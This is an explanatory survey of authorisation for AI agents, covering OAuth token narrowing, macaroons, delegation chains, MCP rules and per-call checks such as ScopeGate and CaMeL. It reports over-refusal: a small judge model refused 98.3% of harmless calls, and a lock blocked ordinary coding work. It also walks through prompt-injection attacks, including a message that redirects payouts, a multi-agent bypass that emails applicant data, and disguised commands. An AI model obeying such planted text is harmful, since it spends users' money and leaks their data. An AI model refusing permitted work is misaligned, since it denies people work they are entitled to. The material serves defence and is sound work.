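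OAuth has several additions that narrow a token, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

**Audience restriction** names the service for which the authorisation server issued the token. A payroll service that receives a token meant for the dashboards should refuse it. The restriction is less effective when one token covers several services. Jones and colleagues specify that a request for several scopes and several services covers every scope at every service. An assistant that requests one token to read dashboards and write tickets therefore also requests permission to write dashboards and read tickets. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

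**Token exchange** lets the assistant trade a token that represents Emily for a new one. If it sends only Emily's token, the result can only be impersonation. If it also sends a token that represents itself, the authorisation server can issue one that names both, with Emily as the subject and the assistant in the `act` field. Emily's original token may contain a `may_act` field, which states who is authorised to act for her, and the server can check this field before agreeing to the exchange. The field serves roughly the same purpose for identities as Lampson's copy flag did for rights.

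**Rich authorisation requests** replace the scope's short label with a structured description. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, explain that a scope can express read access to someone's profile but not a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. Their format has fields for the location, the actions and the specific resource, and each service can define more. A token for Emily's request might contain:

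```
sub: emily
act: { sub: assistant }
aud: https://access.example.com
exp: 14:05
authorization_details:
    type:        access_request
    actions:     submit
    identifier:  acme-usage
    privileges:  view
```

Until 2:05, the assistant can use this token to submit a request for Emily to view the Acme dashboard. It can't approve the request or name another dashboard. In Vuppala's design, the request system also accepts the submission only once, and an identical retry after a timeout returns the original tracking number.

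**Proof of possession** protects against token theft. An ordinary access token is a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who has a copy. With DPoP, one of OAuth's methods for proof of possession, the assistant generates a cryptographic key pair and the authorisation server ties the token to the public key. For each request, the assistant uses the private key to sign a short statement giving the method, the web address and the time. A thief who copies only the token can't sign this statement, but one who controls the assistant's machine can. The statement also doesn't cover the body of the request, where the name of the dashboard might be.

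| What goes wrong | What can stop it |
|---|---|
| Someone presents the token to the payroll service | audience restriction |
| The assistant requests editing rights or a different dashboard | the authorisation details |
| An assistant that may not act for Emily asks for a token | `may_act` |
| A thief copies the token from a log | proof of possession |
| The assistant serves Emily and Frank, and uses Frank's token for Emily's request | none of these |

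The last row shows Gallo's objection to proof of possession. The assistant legitimately holds both tokens and can sign for both, so the service receives a valid proof. Only the software around the model can track which person's request led to this call, so that software has to choose the token on that basis.

The other rows depend on the receiving service reading the fields. If the service checks the signature but ignores `authorization_details`, the narrow token grants as much access as a broad one. Vuppala adds that the organisation has to decide what Emily may delegate, because neither token exchange nor rich authorisation requests determine that.

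Narrowing these tokens automatically is also difficult. When a client requests a reduced token, the authorisation server has to work out whether that token would really grant less. Comparing sets of scopes is often simple, but Lodderstedt and colleagues state that no standard method can compare two arbitrary descriptions, because each service gives the fields its own meaning. For example, `write` may include `read` in one service but not in another.

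### Working through a macaroon

A *macaroon* is a token whose authority its holder can narrow without asking anyone. Researchers at Google described the format in 2014. It relies on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a text and returns a fixed-length signature. Nobody can feasibly work out the key from the signature.

Suppose the shop's payment service accepted macaroons. It chooses a secret key K, which it never gives out, and an identifier for the new macaroon. The first signature is

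s₀ = HMAC(K, "shop-refunds-17").

The shop's ticket system receives the identifier and s₀, which together allow any refund. Before it passes the macaroon to the support agent, it adds two restrictions, using the previous signature as the key each time:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "payment = pay_8841")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount <= 50").

The agent receives the identifier, the text of both restrictions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. If it passes the work to a sub-agent, it can add a time limit in the same way:

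s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time < 15:00").

The sub-agent sends the identifier, the three restrictions and s₃ with its refund request. The payment service recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with s₃. If they match, it checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

| What the sub-agent tries | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 30 dollars at 14:30 | the signatures match and every restriction holds | allowed |
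| Leave out the time limit and present s₃ | the service computes s₂, which doesn't match | refused |
| Change the limit from 50 to 400 | every signature from that point on is different | refused |
| Add "amount <= 400" and refund 400 dollars | the new signature is valid, but the 50-dollar limit still applies | refused |

To remove the time limit, the sub-agent would have to present s₂, but it has only s₃. Computing s₂ from s₃ would require recovering an HMAC's key from its output. Any holder can restrict the right further, because that takes only the current signature, but cannot remove restrictions that earlier holders added.

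The agent that added the time limit still has s₂ and can use the version without the limit. If it leaves that version where the sub-agent can read it, the sub-agent can bypass the time limit. The payment service must also keep track of the refunds it has made, because the signatures don't record use. Otherwise, the sub-agent could request several refunds of 50 dollars before 15:00, and each would satisfy all three restrictions. The refund voucher's `used` variable prevented such reuse.

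A macaroon is also a bearer token unless one of its restrictions ties it to a particular holder or request. Gallo points out that without such a restriction, someone can present the macaroon outside the request it was made for. Because checking a macaroon requires K, any service that can check one can also create an unrestricted one. This is harmless when the payment service checks its own macaroons, but it works poorly among companies that don't trust one another.

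### From user to agent to sub-agent

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, treats the whole chain of delegation as the principal. Each entry records who took part, what rights they had when they delegated, when they did so and for how long. If K₀ is the set of rights recorded for the user and Kₙ the set for the last agent, the effective rights are

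K\* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ.

An action is possible only if it appears in every set. Each step must also grant a subset of the previous step's rights, and Tallam's design rejects any rule that would grant more.

Suppose Carol asks the shop's agent to summarise the invoices in her inbox, and the agent passes part of the work to a finance agent.

| | Read invoices | Pay invoices | Change payout settings |
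|---|---|---|---|
| Carol's rights | yes | yes | yes |
| Granted to the shop's agent for this summary | yes | no | no |
| Finance agent's ordinary rights | yes | yes | no |
| Intersection | yes | no | no |

If an email asks for a payment, the payment now fails because Carol's grant for this task covers only reading. Without that row, the system would intersect only the rights that Carol and the two agents hold in general. All three may pay invoices, so the payment would go through. Somebody therefore has to turn "summarise these invoices" into a set of rights before the agent starts reading the invoices.

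If each step grants a subset of the authority granted by the step before, the last set is already the intersection of them all. Computing the intersection is still useful as a check on a step that granted too much.

In standard token exchange, the authorisation server has to make this calculation. When the finance agent exchanges a token it received from the shop's agent, the new token can name Carol as the subject, the finance agent as the current actor and the shop's agent inside a nested `act` field. But Jones and colleagues require services to leave earlier actors out of access decisions. A payment service that follows the standard can log the shop's agent but can't refuse the payment because of it, so the authorisation server has to remove the right to pay when it issues the new token.

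The intersection rule works less well for services that must do what their users can't. Neither Emily nor her assistant can change permissions on the Acme dashboard. In Vuppala's design, a separate *provisioning service* makes the change after a person with authority over the dashboard approves it. If the chain runs from Emily to the assistant to the provisioning service, the rule forbids the change even after approval, because the first two sets don't include "change permissions". The rule would also stop the setuid program from writing Alice's new password to a file she can't edit.

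Tallam argues that the rule prevents confused deputies because a deputy can never have more authority than its caller. That is true of the authority the rule calculates, but many deputies exist because they have more authority than their callers.

One way to fix the dashboard case is to start a new delegation chain with the approver, who does have the right to grant access. The provisioning service then acts for the approver instead of for Emily. It reads the account, the dashboard and the level of access from the approved record, not from the assistant's messages. The assistant's request led to the approver's decision but gives the service no authority to make the change.

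Alice's password change has no approver, but by Gallo's test she is entitled to *cause* it. When the request reaches a service with a different vocabulary, a policy T translates the rights, so that the rule for each step becomes

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ T(Cᵢ).

For the password program, T would turn "change Alice's password" into "write Alice's entry in the password file". For the payment service, it would turn "refund up to 50 dollars on this payment" into a transfer of at most that amount to the customer's card. The intersection now permits useful services, but its safety depends on T. A policy that translated Alice's right into "write the password file" would let the program change everyone's password, even though every subset test passed. Gallo leaves writing and checking these translations to future work.

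Tallam tested a working version of the part that makes decisions. It computed the reduced rights correctly in every trial and took less than ten microseconds per decision, which suggests it is fast enough to run before every action. The full design has not yet been tested on a live agent benchmark, and Tallam argues for its safety properties without a formal proof. The tests also didn't examine whether an organisation can write accurate sets of rights for real tasks, which is probably harder.

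### Revocation during a task

Suppose Emily's manager takes her off the Acme account while her assistant and a sub-agent are still working. Disabling Emily's original token may not stop them. Jones and colleagues describe token exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one. An implementation can also revoke the tokens made from the original, but the standard doesn't require this.

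A short token lifetime limits how long a sub-agent can keep using a withdrawn right. The example token in the standard lasts one minute. With five-minute tokens, a withdrawn right can stay usable for up to five minutes, and an eight-hour task needs 96 tokens in succession. Tallam forbids delegations without an end date and doesn't let a sub-agent's rights outlast those of the agent that granted them. Long tasks continue through renewals, and each renewal leaves a record.

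Tallam's chain has a gap here, though, because by design it records the rights Emily had when she delegated and ignores later changes. It therefore still counts her lost access to Acme until the grant expires or somebody removes it by another route. This makes the record easy to audit, since an investigator can see what each person could grant at the time, but it reuses an old check, which Saltzer and Schroeder warned against.

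Services can avoid the delay by checking each token with the authorisation server before acting on it. This adds a message to every request, and the service needs a rule for what to do when the server doesn't respond. In Vuppala's design, the provisioning service checks again just before changing the permissions, confirming that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. If Emily has left the Acme account, the workflow pauses for review.

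Macaroons allow a broader cancellation. Every version made from `shop-refunds-17` contains that identifier, so the payment service can block it to cancel the authority of every agent and sub-agent in the chain at once. To cancel only the sub-agent's version, the service needs a mark that distinguishes it from the others.

Stopping a chain can also leave work half done. Gallo leaves open whether revocation should block only future steps, cancel rights already on their way to another service, or end the whole task. The best choice may depend on whether the work can be undone. A half-copied file is easy to delete, but an email can't be unsent, so Tallam requires explicit approval for irreversible actions.

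The only remedy for a borrowed password is to change it. If the NIPRNet report is right, a new password would have locked out the agent, the contractor and anyone who had obtained the old one from the outside website, but it would not have recovered the network map.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Agents increasingly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to reach services. An *MCP client* connected to the model sends tool calls to an *MCP server*, which often calls another service to do the work. The server therefore has two opportunities to misuse a token.

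A server may wrongly accept a token meant for a different server. The 28 July 2026 revision of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires clients to name the intended server when they request a token, and servers to check that each token was issued specifically for them. The restriction is fully effective only if the authorisation server also supports it. Gupta notes in *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* that tokens tied to one server have been mandatory since mid-2025, so the July revision kept an existing rule.

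The other is to forward the client's token to the next service. This is called *token passthrough*, and MCP forbids it. Suppose the shop's agent sends its ticket server a token, and the ticket server forwards it to the payment service. If the payment service accepts it, any server that receives one of the agent's tokens can also spend money. The payment service also can't distinguish the agent's requests from the ticket server's. The ticket server should instead get a separate token for the payment service, for example through token exchange.

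Developers have found this hard to follow. In the developer blog post *mcps identity crisis*, peteski22 (2025) complains that the June 2025 specification prohibited passthrough without giving servers a standard way to authenticate to the next service, and that even official implementations could not follow the recommended practice. Token exchange can solve this where both sides support it, but a server that connects to an older service may have only a shared key, which brings back the problems of a service account.

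Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* also describes a confused deputy attack on *proxy servers*, which connect many MCP clients to one outside service. Suppose a proxy gives agents access to a file store, and the file store knows the proxy by a single client ID. The attack can work as follows:

1. Carol connects her agent through the proxy. The file store asks for her consent and puts a cookie in her browser to remember that she approved the proxy.
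2. Bob registers a client of his own with the proxy, and gives his own web address as the place to send the reply.
3. Bob sends Carol a link that starts a login for his client. Her browser includes the cookie.
4. The file store recognises the proxy and skips the consent page. The proxy sends the resulting login code to Bob's address, and Bob uses it to reach Carol's files.

Carol approved the proxy for her own agent, but the file store can't distinguish her agent from Bob's client. The cloud vendor that used one AWS identity for all its customers had the same weakness. MCP's guidance requires the proxy to ask Carol to approve each client before sending her to the file store, so she would see a request from a client she doesn't recognise.

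Gupta reports that the July revision also deprecated dynamic registration, the automatic process Bob used in step 2, in favour of a published document that describes each client. This should make clients easier to identify, but Carol's approval is still needed because Bob can presumably publish a document too.

### Standards for agent identity

The main OAuth pieces existed before most companies had agents, and standards bodies are still working out how to fit them together. In an April draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) observes that the existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token, and no standard way to indicate an actor's type. One company might therefore use the `act` field to identify a model, another to identify a running copy of an agent, and a third to identify the company that operates the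 agent. A service that receives all three can't apply one rule to them.

An individual submitted this proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, and it was due to expire on 1 November 2026 unless its author renewed it. Rich authorisation requests have a similar gap. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft from June, proposes a standard way for a program to find out which descriptions a service accepts. Developers now have to arrange this between themselves, which is manageable for one dashboard but not for an agent that encounters a new service during a task.

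Government work is at an early stage too. NIST, the American standards agency, has proposed design principles for managing agent identity. Vuppala reads them as calling for one component to decide what an agent attempts and a separate one to decide what it is allowed to do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for Australia's industry department, lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

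Reid and colleagues distinguish deployments by how much governance the agents share. A single organisation can issue identities to all its agents and require its services to check them. Several organisations can do the same if they agree on rules, and a common token format would help most in this case. On the open internet, no authority can require an agent to identify itself, and a service that admits anonymous visitors has no token to check. OpenAI's agent reached the files behind the Medicare portal without an account or password, so a better format for identity tokens would not have kept it out.

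## Checking each action an agent proposes

Many services accept only a broad key, such as the shop's refund key, and can't enforce a finer limit. The shop can enforce one itself by placing a check between the model and the key. This check, called *per-call authorisation*, runs outside the model and uses each tool call and its argument values to allow or block the call before it runs. The agent frameworks that Mellafe Zuvic audited leave this step to developers. Researchers have built several such checks, which differ mainly in who writes the rules and how much legitimate work they block.

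### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic published ScopeGate with the audit in June 2026. It is ordinary code with no model in it, and it asks four questions about each call:

1. Does the policy list this tool?
2. Is each restricted argument in its set of allowed values?
3. If the call moves money, is the amount a finite number between zero and the limit?
4. If the tool requires protection against repeats, does the call come with an *idempotency key*, a unique label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once?

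In the fifth stage, ScopeGate refuses the call by default unless it passes all four checks. It also refuses the call if its own code hits an error.

Suppose a message in the ticket queue persuades the agent to redirect the shop's payouts, and the model writes this call:

```
name:       update_payout_account
arguments:  account = "acct_ATTACKER_999"
```

The policy lists the tool, so the call passes the first check. The allowed set for `account` contains only `acct_MERCHANT_001`, so the second check fails and the tool never runs. The attacker can persuade the model to write any account number, but the allowed set is outside the model's context. Mellafe Zuvic requires every part of the policy to come from data no model has written and to stay fixed throughout the conversation. If the agent could add accounts to the set, a malicious email could change the rule as well as the call.

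The shop could use this to enforce both of its refund limits. When an employee opens a ticket, the shop's software would add that ticket's payment to the allowed set and set the limit to 50 dollars. But ScopeGate checks each call separately and keeps no running total, so an agent could split a 400-dollar refund into eight refunds of 50 dollars unless the shop's software issues only one idempotency key per ticket.

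An early version of the amount check let through a value that isn't an amount. Computers represent the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero, with a special value called NaN, for "not a number". Asking whether NaN is greater or less than anything always gives the answer "false". The early check worked roughly like this:

```
if amount > limit: refuse
```

With NaN the condition is false, so the check didn't refuse the call. The corrected version describes an acceptable amount and refuses everything else:

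```
if not (is_finite(amount) and 0 <= amount <= limit): refuse
```

The shop's refund voucher, which refuses if `amount <= 0 or amount > limit`, has the same fault.

Mellafe Zuvic found the NaN fault with 48 prepared attacks, which also included misspelled tool names, invisible characters and missing keys. None of the 48 gets past the corrected version. In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. These results are encouraging, but Mellafe Zuvic wrote the 48 attacks and had already used them to correct the code.

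There is much less evidence about wrongful refusals. ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls in the main test, but a check that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow all 10 about 6 percent of the time.

### CaMeL's fixed plan

ScopeGate can compare an account number with a list only if somebody can write the list in advance. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), instead fixes the agent's plan using only the user's request, then tracks where each value came from.

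*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a *privileged* model reads the request and the tool descriptions, then writes the whole plan as a Python program. This model never receives what the tools return. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records which sources each value came from, and checks each tool call against a security policy.

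Suppose Carol asks the agent to pay this month's invoice from the shop's packaging supplier. The plan might be:

```
invoice = find_email(sender="billing@packaging.example")
amount  = quarantined_model("What is the total?", invoice)
account = quarantined_model("Which account should be paid?", invoice)
pay(account, amount)
```

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward Carol's inbox, the instruction has no effect because the program has no step that sends email. But the invoice could also contain an attacker's account number, and the program would then pay the attacker while running exactly as written. CaMeL needs a policy to prevent this. The interpreter records that `account` came from an email, so the policy could require the account to come from Carol's request or the shop's own supplier records.

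This protection makes agents less useful, though estimates of the cost vary widely. Most come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, which also plants malicious text in the results of tool calls. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent completed 77 percent of the tasks with CaMeL and 84 percent without it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) accordingly describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, found much larger losses on harmless tasks from three of AgentDojo's four areas:

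| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% |

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 and let 4 attacks through. The tests used different models and software to connect CaMeL to the benchmark, which could explain much of the variation. CaMeL's privileged model also has a difficult task, because it must write a working program before it has seen any of the data.

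CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, built a system of three agents and protected each with CaMeL. They asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents followed their plans. But the coordinating agent's plan pasted the summary into its request to the third agent:

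```
notification_agent(f"Send this summary to Julie via Slack: {summary}")
```

The third agent treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. On their own benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0 percent with the fix. So the flaw is real, but the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited it. The fix also reduced the number of completed tasks, though less for stronger models. They ran these tests without CaMeL's security policies, so the results concern only its control over the plan.

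Other researchers have criticised or extended the design. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some features of Python make it hard to prove where information in a plan can go, and recommends a purpose-built language. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its CaMeL agent used about 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an unprotected agent. Fake cookie banners could still fool it, even with extra checks on what the screen showed. A plan can specify a click, but another model still has to find the target on the screen.

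### Writing a policy for each task

Other systems let the agent choose its steps as it goes and limit its permissions for each task.

In Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, a model writes the policy. Suppose a user asks an agent to do what Alice's latest email says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the policy model proposes adding permission to read email and post to Slack. A *solver*, a program that works out whether logical conditions can be true together, then compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

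A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Otherwise it needs approval. If another email tricks the model into adding permission to forward the inbox, the solver flags that too.

The solver can determine whether an update would expand permissions, but not whether the expansion is justified. Both of these proposals came from text in an email. In their main AgentDojo test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. The attack success rate still fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. Because the solver's warnings had no effect in this test, the result is good evidence for the policies the model wrote, but not for the solver. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results could cause Progent's updates to loosen its restrictions.

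*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) avoids that risk with CapScope, a system for coding agents. CapScope sets the maximum permissions for a task before the agent reads any project files or tool results, and sub-agents can receive only some of those permissions. This prevents a malicious file from raising the maximum, but it also prevents the agent from gaining permissions for a legitimate need it discovers during the task, such as Alice's request for a Slack message.

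*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the OAuth scopes that services already define. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers every tool in it, treating scopes that cover more tools as more sensitive. It then asks the user to approve any scope they haven't already granted. When Zhu and colleagues gave the same job to language models, proprietary models found the smallest set 70 to 83 percent of the time and open-source models 20 to 34 percent.

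But a malicious plan can still do harm with the smallest set of permissions it needs, so the user has to notice that the plan is malicious. After approval, MiniScope doesn't distinguish between calls within the same scope, so permission to send one email allows others. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), there may also be more than one smallest set, a possibility the MiniScope paper does not discuss. For example, if one scope covers mail and calendars and another covers mail and contacts, either would let an agent read mail, but neither is narrower than the other.

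Developers write AgentCap policies by hand. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives a rule for sending money that allows one payment within 30 seconds, only after a balance check, and only for listed purposes. The recipient must also appear in trusted information, such as the user's request, so AgentCap can stop a payment to an attacker's account that appears only in untrusted text. CaMeL needs a separate policy to catch that payment. The purpose check is weaker because the model supplies the purpose and AgentCap only confirms that the policy lists it.

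On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced attack success from 45.6 to 5.1 percent with GPT-4o and from 33.2 percent to zero with GPT-5.4. The agents completed 3 and 7 fewer of the 97 harmless tasks, respectively. Some of the attacks that still succeeded used arguments or data fields that the policy hadn't marked as sensitive or untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies before the tests and didn't change them afterwards, but they had read the descriptions of the benchmark's tasks. A shop can't read its customers' future requests, so its policies would probably block more legitimate work.

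| | Who writes the policy | What the software enforces outside the model | Cost in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | a model, from the user's request | tool names and argument values | fell from 81 to 68 percent in AgentCap's tests with GPT-4o |
| MiniScope | services define the scopes, a solver chooses, and the user approves | scopes | not among its three main measures |
| AgentCap | a developer | tools, sources of arguments, order, time and number of uses | fell by 3.1 points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4 |

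Shi and colleagues reported that Progent maintained the agent's usefulness. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao attribute the lower score in their test to policies that allowed only the argument values the model had anticipated. *SecureClaw* also reports a low score for Progent, 59 of 97 harmless tasks. Both low scores come from developers of competing systems, who had less reason to make Progent perform well. MiniScope's main measures were the size of its permission sets, the time it added (1 to 6 percent) and how often it asked the user.

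### A comparison of checks for coding agents

Coding agents are especially hard to control because they can run almost any command. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) describe a November comparison of several ways to check them, using 132 malicious tool calls and 120 harmless ones. A list of forbidden text patterns blocked 43.9 percent of the attacks and refused no harmless calls. A small language model, asked to judge each call, blocked every attack but also refused 98.3 percent of the harmless calls.

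The judge's perfect score at blocking attacks means little, because a check that refused everything would score the same. Hegelich and colleagues acknowledge that the judge, a model with four billion parameters and very brief instructions, was close to a worst case. They expect a leading model to refuse harmless work far less often.

They also tested sequences of five steps, where each step might look harmless on its own:

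| Check | Attack sequences blocked | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised per-action policy | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Lock on most actions after reading outside text | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Hegelich and colleagues' own system | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The idealised policy listed exactly the tools, programs, folders and websites that the legitimate work needed. In one attack it missed, an agent read a secret and wrote an encoded copy to `notes.txt`. A second agent read the file and sent its contents to a permitted website. The policy allowed every step, so catching the attack would require a record that the file contained a secret.

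A per-action check could have caught the other two missed attacks by inspecting the contents of the files involved. One attack used an archive that would unpack files outside the project folder, and the other wrote an executable program into an ordinary file. Only two of the four cases are therefore clear evidence that a check needs to remember earlier steps.

The lock recorded too little detail. Much programming work begins with reading a bug report, but once an agent had read one, the lock stopped it from editing code or running tests. Hegelich and colleagues' system labels data separately by how trustworthy and how secret it is. After reading and summarising a public bug report, an agent can still edit files and run isolated tests, but it can't run arbitrary commands or use the network. An agent that has read a secret can't do either of those things, even if everything it has read is trustworthy.

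Hegelich and colleagues built the winning system, the tests, and the versions of the competing checks used in them. Their system initially blocked 93.9 percent of the single-call attacks, then 100 percent after they added five rules for attacks it had missed. The first figure is the better guide to how it would handle unfamiliar attacks, though they also wrote the attacks it was tested on. The harmless tests were prepared calls and short sequences, so they don't show whether an agent could finish a real programming project under these rules.

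### Asking a person

Alternatively, a person can approve the agent's actions. Zhu and colleagues found several arrangements in use in late 2025. When users connected Claude to their own MCP servers, it showed them every call and its arguments. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asked only about riskier actions, such as using the network. ChatGPT and Claude asked once at the start for connections to services like Gmail, and some agents that people built themselves never asked.

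Asking about every call gives people the most chances to stop a mistake, but it also encourages them to approve without reading, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Progent and MiniScope report how often a system would ask. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, 6 percent of policy updates needed approval. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope's confirmation rate ranged from 18 to 60 percent, depending on the type of user.

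Neither figure measures how often a tired person approves something harmful. Shi and colleagues tested two extremes instead. When the user approved every expansion, 1.0 percent of attacks succeeded, and with a careful reviewer, none did. But they assumed the reviewer understood security and would reject malicious recipients, so the second result doesn't show how well most people would do.

A person can only review what the system shows them. The prompt "Allow `update_payout_account`?" omits the most important detail, the new account number. A better prompt would show the old and new numbers and show that the new one came from a customer's message. The software should take these details from the call itself, because a model that has been misled might write an inaccurate summary.

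Commands need more preparation before a person reviews them. Hegelich and colleagues point out that an attacker can encode a command to look like random letters, or use invisible characters to change the order in which text appears on screen. The person might then approve a different command from the one the computer runs. The researchers' system decodes the command and removes the invisible characters before asking for approval.

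The system also has to enforce the person's decision. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* summarises a survey of AI agents in network and IT operations that recommends separating proposals from execution. The model can investigate a problem and draft a change, but has no authority to apply it. A separate gate runs automatic checks, sends changes that could cause widespread damage to a person for approval, and applies approved changes in stages so that operators can reverse them.

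This works only if the gate carries out exactly the change the person approved. If the agent must resubmit the call after approval, it could submit a different amount, much as Bob redirected his link between `access()` and `open()`. The system should save the proposal, show the person the saved version, and execute that version without having the model generate it again.

### Purpose and open-ended tasks

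Suppose a customer asks only when her kettle will arrive, and the agent refunds her 30 dollars. ScopeGate would allow this, because the tool is on the list, the payment belongs to the assigned ticket, and the amount is under 50 dollars. AgentCap would require a stated purpose, and the model could give "resolve complaint". CaMeL would allow it too if the privileged model had put the refund in its plan. These checks can establish that a value is permitted, but not that the shop wanted the refund.

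The shop could require a damage report for each refund, but somebody would have to decide what counts as one, and a customer could write a false report. Another model could judge whether each refund makes sense, but it might make the same mistakes as the agent or refuse too many legitimate refunds. People can struggle with such judgements too. On a second benchmark, ASB, 3.9 percent of attacks succeeded despite Progent. Most of these attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools and seemed relevant to the task. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could identify the malicious tools without already knowing which tools to trust.

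Rules are easiest to write for routine work like refunds. They are harder to write for a task like "Close every open complaint by Friday", which might require refunds, replacement orders, discount codes and messages to a delivery company. Nobody may know which until the agent has read the complaints. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that useful agents need authority that can change, because their tasks vary and they choose tools as they work. A policy that allows everything the agent might need also gives an attacker more to use, but a narrow one will block some of the work.

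Deriving permissions from the request doesn't settle this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that there can be several reasonable ways to turn a request into permissions, and that a manipulated request may ask for too many. It also finds no agreed way to evaluate systems that derive permissions this way. It recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.
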